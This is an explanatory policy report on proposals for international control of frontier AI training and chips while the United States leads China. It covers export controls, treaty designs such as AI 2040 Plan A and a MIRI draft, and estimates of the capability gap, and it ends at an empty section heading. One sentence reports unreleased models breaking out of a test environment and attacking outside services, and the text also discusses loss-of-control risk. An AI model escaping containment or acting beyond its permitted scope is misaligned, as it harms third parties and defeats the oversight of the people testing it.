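# International control of frontier AI training and chips while one country leads

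## What would be controlled, and what it means for one country to lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which can write, program, do research and operate a computer. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and the American companies are ahead. Several proposals would place the training of these models, or the chips that training needs, under an international authority. This would be a body or standing arrangement between states with the power to inspect, license, limit or own frontier AI training or chips. No such authority exists. American officials proposed one for atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the American lead was a difficulty then too.

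### How a frontier model comes about

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Software adjusts the weights as the model works through examples and makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

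Until recently, most AI progress came from making pre-training bigger. Bengio and colleagues find that more of it now comes from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss this growing source of progress, so "training run" should cover any computation that produces a model or makes it more capable.

Running a finished model is harder to police than a large training run, which happens in few places and is hard to hide. People use models everywhere, a single copy needs little hardware, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. For this reason, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that rules on how people use AI cannot be enough against the most severe dangers, and that governments also need some control over development.

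### Counting computation

Compute is the computing capacity used for AI: chips, data centres and the electricity they need. Every proposal to limit compute uses two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware capacity equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

How much training compute a given number of chips can supply depends on how long they run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 750 H100s would need about two months for a run of R1's size, and 16 would need about eight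 years. An American export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at about 750 H100s. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

FLOP do not measure capability, though. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with about a third as many operations each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. After three years at that rate, the 16 chips could match R1 in three and a half months. A fixed limit on training compute therefore allows more capable models over time unless somebody keeps lowering it or also restricts research on algorithms.

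### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. The work passes through a handful of firms in a handful of countries.

| Step | Main firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC; Samsung on a smaller scale | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
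| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Data centres | Large cloud and AI companies | United States above all, but also China, Southeast Asia and elsewhere |

The AI chip supply chain starts with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits onto silicon. ASML is the only company that makes them, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. According to an undated MacroPolo overview, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. TSMC uses the machines to make the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. Memory makers supply stacks of very fast memory, which TSMC places beside the logic in one package. The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work as a single system.

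The steps in the supply chain depend on one another. The memory maker SK Hynix is buying about $8 billion of EUV machines by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*), so restricting lithography would also affect memory. The component in shortest supply also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory did afterwards. China had been a major buyer of that memory until American rules cut off its access. By the second half of 2025, four American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply.

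China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has not moved beyond an older generation of chips, though Chinese firms do better at packaging and testing, according to MacroPolo's overview. China also has ample electricity, and it generated more than twice as much as the United States last year, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

No country in the table holds the whole supply chain. The United States leads in design and owns much of the data centre capacity, but it makes neither the lithography machines nor most of the advanced chips. It shares its lead in chip supply with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so an authority that controlled chips would need the cooperation of those governments whatever Washington and Beijing agreed.

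### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give the standard argument for controlling hardware. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Chips have known specifications, so inspectors can count them and work out what they could do. Few firms make them, so a government can track new chips from the factory.

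Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips because they aren't physical. Once a method is public, people can easily copy it, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The argument has limits, some of which its proponents raise. Specialised models, in biology for example, can be dangerous without much compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may come to use other kinds of hardware. Developers can also cheaply acquire some of a stronger model's ability by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The Institute for Progress says Chinese companies do this with American models. Control over chips therefore strongly affects who can make the largest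 advances, but has much less effect on who can copy them afterwards.

Governments already use this hold through export controls, which are national rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad without a licence. The United States has applied such rules to advanced chips for China since October 2022, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and has both tightened and loosened them in that time. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

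In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules to cover remote access, meaning the rental of computing power in a third country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750 H100s for that amount. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies.

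These licences, thresholds and customer checks resemble what an international authority would need, but one government writes the rules and can reverse them within a year. The rules also put no limit on what American companies train. BIS (2026) justified the November rule as protecting national security and American technology, so a Chinese official has little reason to see it as a step towards shared restraint.

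### Why some want international control and others oppose it

The most serious worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can stop them. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are on course to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that human extinction could follow. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% thought that once AI outperforms people at every task, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 10%. These estimates are opinions, but smaller failures have already happened. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

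Misuse is a separate concern because a person could use an obedient AI to build a weapon or break into a network. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of mid-2025, AI had given novices no significant measured help towards biological weapons, though models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

Either danger might justify national regulation, but the case for international control rests on the race between countries. A government that restrains its own companies bears all the disadvantages and gains little if a rival continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Each side can therefore prefer to keep racing even if it believes the race is dangerous.

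Opponents first object that more capable AI could bring new medicines and faster growth, and that every year of restraint delays them. The strength of this objection depends on what the restraint covers. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The Institute for Progress, which is wary of slowing AI at all, would set thresholds for the riskiest automated AI research. If developers crossed them, chips and staff would move to safety work or to wider use of existing models. The Institute thinks innovation as a whole need not slow.

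Concentrated power is a harder problem because the authority creates it by doing its job. A body that knows where the chips are and decides who may train on them has a great deal of influence over economies and armies. Sastry and colleagues count this among the main risks of governing compute, along with leaks of commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues answer that having no agreement would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people would then end up controlling superintelligence. That answer persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else will see the authority itself as the largest foreseeable concentration of power.

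Compliance may also be unequal, and a state that hides a data centre gains on every state that obeys the limits. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, which is why their proposal relies so heavily on inspection. They also list giving up the American lead among the proposal's drawbacks, though a follower would have no lead to give up.

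### Three kinds of lead

"The United States is ahead" can refer to a lead in capability, compute or chip supply. A lead in capability is measured by how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A lead in compute is the ratio of the computing power each side can use, and a lead in chip supply is the ratio of what each side and its partners can produce. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months in capability, tenfold in compute and 50- to 100-fold in chip supply.

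The gap narrows from 50- or 100-fold in production to tenfold in use because chips and computing power cross the border anyway. The United States has approved some sales, and smugglers have moved other chips. Foreign foundries may also be producing for Chinese buyers who operate through third countries. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model as of August 2026, on Nvidia chips in Thailand that it reached through a cloud service. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

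Tenfold compute then yields only months of capability, partly because methods spread and distillation lets a follower skip some of the work.

These leads can also disappear in different ways. A thief who copied a model's weights could wipe out a capability lead in a day, and the Institute for Progress does not think AI companies can currently prevent that, though the follower would still have only a tenth as many chips to run the stolen model on. One licensing decision in Washington can shrink a compute lead. A lead in chip supply should last longest, because a rival has to reproduce machines that took decades to develop, but it holds only while the allied governments cooperate. It is also the easiest to bargain with, because the leader can sell chips in stages and stop if the other side cheats, but cannot take back a model or method it has handed over.

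A lead may give the leading country room to bargain, because it can slow down a little without losing its lead and has chips that its rival wants. But the leading country may see no reason to bargain if staying ahead looks better than any deal, and the rival may see no reason to trust a limit agreed now that could keep it in second place for good.

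## Choosing the form of the authority

Who sets a limit and what it covers determine whether it would keep China in second place. Proposals for an authority differ mainly in how much control each government would give to a common body. In the loosest design, each country regulates its own companies and lets its rivals check on them. In the tightest, one jointly owned project trains frontier models and everyone else has to stop training them. Between these extremes, the United States and China could jointly administer a cap on training, or an inspectorate could decide which countries may buy advanced chips.

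### National regulators that check on each other

The most detailed design of the loose kind is *AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It presents the group's plan, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country acts in its own interest.

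*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) outlines a deal in 2029 under which each country declares its computing facilities and all new training stops during a long negotiation. Training resumes in the early 2030s in data centres that both sides monitor, under a ceiling on capability that they raise together. They halt training again in the mid-2030s, once the models match the best human experts, and use those models to study how to keep more capable ones under control before going ahead with them around 2040.

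Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator above them, and everyone could verify what the others were doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo. The agreement would start with the United States and China and later take in every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Alexander describes these later members as observers with hardly any vote. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

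Public disclosure would replace much of the work that a regulator might otherwise do. Frontier companies would have to publish how they train their models, including architecture, methods and safety techniques. They would keep the weights private, because a covert project could build on public weights and anyone can strip the safeguards out of a public model. The group's aim, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is to have "multiple companies across multiple countries" scale up slowly instead of racing each other in secret.

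A dispute in the scenario shows how decisions would be made. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for a model to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators have no objection. American regulators and independent assessors want a ban, because safety checks take place before a model's release and would miss whatever it learned afterwards. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, the governments forbid whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

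*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) quotes this episode and objects that Plan A contains no procedure for making decisions. Governments usually sign agreements to limit the use of threats, as members of the World Trade Organization do when they accept its system for settling disputes. The critic also doubts that the omission is an oversight. A procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither government would let other countries cast the deciding vote. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, and that even muddling through would improve on the present. That may well be true, but an official deciding whether to sign would still want to know how a dispute could be decided against their country.

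The missing procedure matters more because the two countries would be arguing under a threat. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed after years of chip production, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Plan A would therefore have each country build its new data centres where its rival could reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its own chips before the other side could seize them. Chips could also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to run. The group calls this arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

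The critic sees two ways for the threat to go wrong. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that a launch has happened, but experts would have to judge whether a rival's AI work had become dangerous, and they often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips could also profit from destroying everyone's. If the threat failed, the new chips would remain for the next race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this matters little to someone who already puts the risk of extinction from a runaway at 99%, but a lot to someone who puts it at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent any runaway, because the extra chips could create the danger.

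Under Plan A, the United States would give up most of its lead in capability. Its companies would publish their methods, and Kokotajlo counts letting other companies and countries catch up among the plan's principles. The United States would also give China a means of switching off the newest American data centres. China would open its own research and facilities in the same way, but Alexander notes that it is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. China's main reason to sign is therefore the chance to close the American lead.

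This reasoning assumes that China believes it is falling behind, and the deal's critic isn't sure it does. China trails in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to escape a decline they don't expect. The scenario's author conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that being a few months behind could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the party falling behind generally does.

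If that is right, a plan has to explain why the leading country would agree, and Plan A largely assumes that it would. Plan A expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo now favours an easier start, in which the United States regulates at home and then invites China to match it. He argues that the American regulation would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

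The plan would also affect people who never train a model. Kokotajlo would keep data centres that serve customers private, but the critic considers that guarantee weak. By the critic's account, companies would promise to keep no record of queries on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents and make a partial promise for another 100 million. Up to 100 billion would run with no such promise, and governments could have physical access to the traffic in readable form. Full privacy would then cover about one part in a million of the world's AI computing. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. This suggests that the level of privacy is negotiable, though governments could reduce it as easily as increase it.

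Trust remains a problem even with all this openness. Alexander describes the deal as one that neither side could cheat on, but *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) points out that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

Another objection is that researchers who may publish freely will eventually find a method so efficient that controls on large data centres no longer matter. The reader who raised this, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, would make spreading such knowledge a crime and put Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another participant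 argued that if the two governments shared the secret of an efficient method, each could use it in a covert project without the other noticing. Publication would give the method to everybody, so neither secrecy nor openness keeps the deal safe after such a discovery. Plan A slows algorithmic research to some extent but does not ban it, as a stricter design would.

### A common cap with a veto for each side

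Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty with such a ban. All parties would form a coalition, but at first only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. The Council would set policy, adopt and fund the budget, approve inspections of suspicious sites and appoint a Director-General to a four-year term. The Director-General would head a Coalition Technical Body, with divisions for tracking chips, checking what they compute and controlling research.

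Unlike Plan A, the draft has a decision procedure. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the existing rule would stand if the United States and China disagreed. In an emergency, however, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, unmonitored chips or research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

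Its central rule is a cap on the number of operations in a training run. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so the time each run would take on 16 H100s shows how well the cap and the limit on chips fit together. As before, the times are based on the assumption that the chips work at half their top speed.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
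|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval beforehand, then monitoring | A week to two years |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

Scher and colleagues chose the limit on chips so that an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be practical. This works fairly well for new models but less well for post-training, where a small hidden cluster could reach the limit in ten weeks. The draft also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so today's best models would fall under the stricter limit, which the smallest hidden clusters could break.

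For a run in the monitored range, the developer would first report all its code and data, along with an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site, and each side would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved techniques. The Technical Body could later ask for copies of the model in progress and order a pause if the model's behavior was worrying. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company's run inside the United States, even one using a four-hundredth of the operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, and an American inspector would have the same power in China. Exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other uses could be generous, but either member could veto them too.

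Other countries would have much less say. The Council could let them join its discussions without voting rights, and could later add members by consensus. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of these chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors in under a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

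Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their proposal, but the thresholds seem likely to preserve much of that lead. American companies could go on running the models they already had. Chinese companies could hardly train models as capable, because the cap is below the computation used to train R1 and the research that might make up the difference would be illegal. Distillation could narrow the gap, but only if the Technical Body approved it. The United States would give up the chance to get further ahead, which is worth a great deal if superintelligence is close. A Chinese negotiator would still notice that the cap leaves the United States with the better models and about ten times the computing power to run them. China would gain protection against an American breakthrough and a veto over further training everywhere, but it would not catch up unless the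 parties also shared models or chips.

The most likely failure is that the rules stay fixed while the technology changes. Requiring consensus stops either country from loosening the cap alone, but it also lets either country block a tighter one. This might not matter if the ban on research held. But if methods kept improving, in secret or in exempt fields, the cap would have to fall, and the government that benefited most from the new methods could veto the reduction. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, which makes a ban easier to enforce than a ban on AI research in general. It would still require governments to restrict what scientists work on, a part of the draft that Scher and colleagues say they dislike.

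Plan A also considers a long halt, called Plan S. It is sympathetic to the idea but argues that even a good version would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It recommends the halt to someone who expects the deal to last and thinks more capable models would do little for safety research in its early years. Someone who expects the deal to break down should instead use the time to build better models under supervision and get help from them. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), doubts that this help would be worth having, because people who work with AI on the problem are likely to settle on wrong answers. Scher and colleagues add that developers can't reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a ceiling that rises with capability may rise too far.

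This disagreement is partly about technology, and no institutional design can settle that part. The political obstacle is clearer. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they offered the draft so that one would be ready if that changed.

### Chips in return for inspection

The designs in this group would require less of a government that is not yet frightened. A common body would set standards for national regulation and judge whether each country met them, and only countries that passed could buy advanced chips. This would give an outside body a permanent role, which the United States and China would not divide between themselves. How much it restrained training would depend on the standards.

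In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed such a system with two institutions modeled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor and harmonize national rules for frontier AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips.

Cullen O'Keefe proposes a similar design in *Chips for Peace* (2024), but he puts more weight on what members would receive. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly by controlling the supply of chips. He begins with the United States and its allies, which reflects who makes the chips, so China would not be a member when the founders wrote the rules.

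In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version that puts more emphasis on trade. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions and leave national regulators to supervise companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee aviation. Certified countries could refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country with a large export industry would then have a reason to join even if it had enough chips. The proposal excludes military AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept. But the same kind of model can serve civilian and military purposes, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a training run into a military programme.

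This family of designs would require the leader to give up less than Plan A or the treaty draft would. The United States would have to submit its own regulation to outside judgement and stop using chip licences purely as it liked, but it could keep its models, its research secrets and most of its lead. A follower would get a dependable supply of chips under published conditions, which would be worth having after several years of shifting American export rules. The American lead in compute would shrink if certified members could buy as many chips as they wanted, but if the founders set quotas, members could comply fully and still remain behind.

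Enforcement would be lopsided. The threat to withhold chips works against countries that can't make their own, and China currently can't make the best ones. Only the Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean governments could make a similar threat against the United States, and all of them have strong reasons not to quarrel with Washington. A country behind in AI could fairly ask what would happen if the inspectorate found an American company in breach.

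China could also decline the offer. It already lives with American export controls, and an agency founded by the United States and its allies would look like the same controls under an international name. Every new restriction gives Chinese firms another reason to develop their own chips, and each improvement in those chips would weaken the authority's only strong sanction. This design will therefore most likely become a club of rich countries that governs its own members and leaves out its main rival. It would help somewhat against misuse and accidents but would not end the race.

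### One project that alone may train

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the largest transfer of power in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs all kinds of mental work at a human level. The consortium would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such development everywhere else. Members would fund it jointly and share the benefits, and companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept the ban.

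People use "CERN for AI" to mean several different things, not always this design. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, used it in 2024 for a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. The original CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does not stop anyone else from studying particles. A joint AI laboratory without a ban would be one more competitor at the frontier and could speed up the race. This design's power comes from the ban, which would need much the same monitoring of chips and training as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

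*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) discusses a less equal arrangement. Intelsat built the first worldwide satellite communications network from 1964 on, with the United States as its dominant member. In an AGI project modelled on it, the United States would start with the most influence over decisions, and other countries would buy in and gain some say. Belfield has a similar idea, in which a partnership of the American government, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Neither arrangement would initially need China's consent, but without China neither would offer a way to deal with a rival Chinese project.

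An equal consortium would require the leader to give up the most. American companies would have to hand over or close their frontier work, and the government would surrender a national advantage to a body in which it was one of several members. An American-led consortium would avoid much of that loss by giving the other members less. China would gain most from equal membership, since its researchers would work at the frontier without first having to catch up. They would also learn enough to help a national project if China later left. American researchers would likewise learn enough to help a national project if the United States left, and the country would have more chips at home for a breakout.

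Location would matter as much as votes, because a government hosting the weights and chips could seize them in a crisis even if the founding treaty prohibited it. Members could divide the chips between countries, but then each country's share might be too small for a frontier training run, and the project would stop whenever a large member withdrew. A single project would also give thieves one target holding the most valuable weights in the world.

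Kokotajlo objects to the monopoly itself because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or a single president, to control the most capable AI. Plan A therefore keeps several companies in several countries at the frontier. A commenter under *Is it Actually a Deal?* goes further and argues that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that leaves power with the people in charge, who would rationally choose it instead. This may be too sweeping, since governments sometimes accept limits on themselves. But the argument is especially strong for a joint project, because companies and countries outside it would have no comparable models to resist with.

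Scher and colleagues also argue that an international body would know no better than the companies how to make superintelligence safe. A joint project would have the advantage of removing the pressure to hurry, but its members would still have to decide whether to take the next step. The treaty draft therefore puts the halt first and mentions a project under worldwide monitoring only as a possible condition for lifting it, alongside years of demonstrated progress in safety research.

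### What each form does to the lead

| Form | Who belongs and decides | What it limits | What the leader gives up | What the follower gains | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal regulation | US and China first; each regulates at home and bargains over disputes | Capability and unsafe training methods | Research secrets and most of its capability lead | Methods and a tie | A dispute that nobody has a procedure to settle |
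| Common cap | US and China by consensus; other parties without a vote | Operations per training run, and research | The chance to get further ahead | Safety from a breakthrough, and a veto | The cap stays put while methods improve |
| Chips for inspection | Probably the US and its allies first; an agency certifies members | Access to chips, and training as far as the standards do | Freedom to regulate and license as it likes | A dependable supply of chips | China stays out and makes its own |
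| Equal joint project | All members | All frontier training outside the project | Its national frontier programme | Full access to the frontier | A large member leaves or seizes the assets |
| American-led joint project | Members, with the US dominant | Training outside the project, if members agree to a ban | Some votes and benefits | A minority share, if it joins | A rival project continues outside |

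Chips for inspection and the American-led project both depend on one country or alliance having something that others want and can't get elsewhere. They would also tend to preserve that lead, because the founders would write the rules and have little reason to give up the advantage that attracted the other members. Generous chip sales or a planned shift in votes could offset this, but the founders would have to promise it at the start, when they had the least need to make concessions.

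Reciprocal regulation also starts with an American lead, because China negotiates out of fear of falling behind. Open research would then remove most of the lead in capability, though American companies might still have more chips. An equal joint project would end the lead immediately, provided that members also closed their national programmes.

Unlike the other forms, the common cap does not need a leader. Two equal countries could sign it on the same terms, and might find it easier to do so. Its effect depends on when it is signed. A cap signed today would preserve an American advantage in existing models, while one signed after China had caught up would preserve a tie. Beijing therefore has a reason to delay a cap that it might otherwise accept, and to sign a deal like Plan A early, while there are still American methods to learn from. Washington has reason to sign a cap early and delay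 a deal like Plan A.

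## Measuring the lead and how fast it can close

Whether the United States or China gains by waiting depends on how large the American lead is and whether it is growing. Published estimates of the lead from 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months in capability, and from sevenfold to sixteenfold in compute. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

### Turning test scores into months

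The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have made every model at the top of the index since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The scores behind these figures end in December 2025. To work out how a treaty should end, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the seven-month lead will continue. That is reasonable for a long-run average, but the lead in any given month can be quite different.

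Release dates alone can shift the measured lead. In July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the index. Google had reached 144.0 in March and OpenAI 146.8 in April, so China was three or four months behind. The main Chinese models released that autumn scored no higher, so by mid-December the lead had grown to about eight months. The gap in actual ability between the two countries' laboratories probably grew much less.

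*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lead. One can count back to the American model that scored just above the Chinese model, count back to the one that scored just below it, or fit smooth trend lines to both countries' results and measure the distance between them. The blogger prefers the trend lines. Negotiators should too, because a single model release shifts them less.

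The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, between 141.0 and 147.2. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so that range equals about five months of progress.

Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. It finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The results can differ because the lag in months is measured from an older model with a similar score, while the gap in points is measured from the current leader, which may have just jumped ahead.

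This measure leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones, so it does not compare countries. It is more useful for judging what a covert project could download.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the American government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. In cyber operations, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

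CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used nine current benchmarks in cyber operations, software, science and mathematics. It then fitted a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and the AI models' ability together. For the capability tests, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap on cyber tasks. According to NDTV, it judged GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. A lead in cyber operations matters a great deal to governments, but it can't be used to measure a lead in other areas.

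Popular rankings can give a very different impression, because a model can write answers that people like and still fail at long, difficult technical work. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. The British and American testers then examined Kimi K3 together and found it far behind the best American models at attacking software, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

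Percentages also make the lead look small. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual survey. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Converting such a gap into months requires knowing how quickly models gain points on the test used.

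The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. In CAISI's trials, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Strong models get similar scores on easy questions, and developers can prepare for public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

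By late November 2026 the lead again looked wide. The best American model scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of the difference from earlier results is due to a recent change in the firm's method. The article also reports an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lead could grow to nine months. This is a forecast based on tighter controls, and nobody has measured a lead of that size in this period.

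A sensible working estimate of the lead in publicly available models is therefore six to eight months, and less for some cyber tasks. This estimate excludes models that companies have not released publicly, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Chinese and American negotiators each have to allow for the other country having stronger models that nobody outside the companies has tested.

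### Counting the chips

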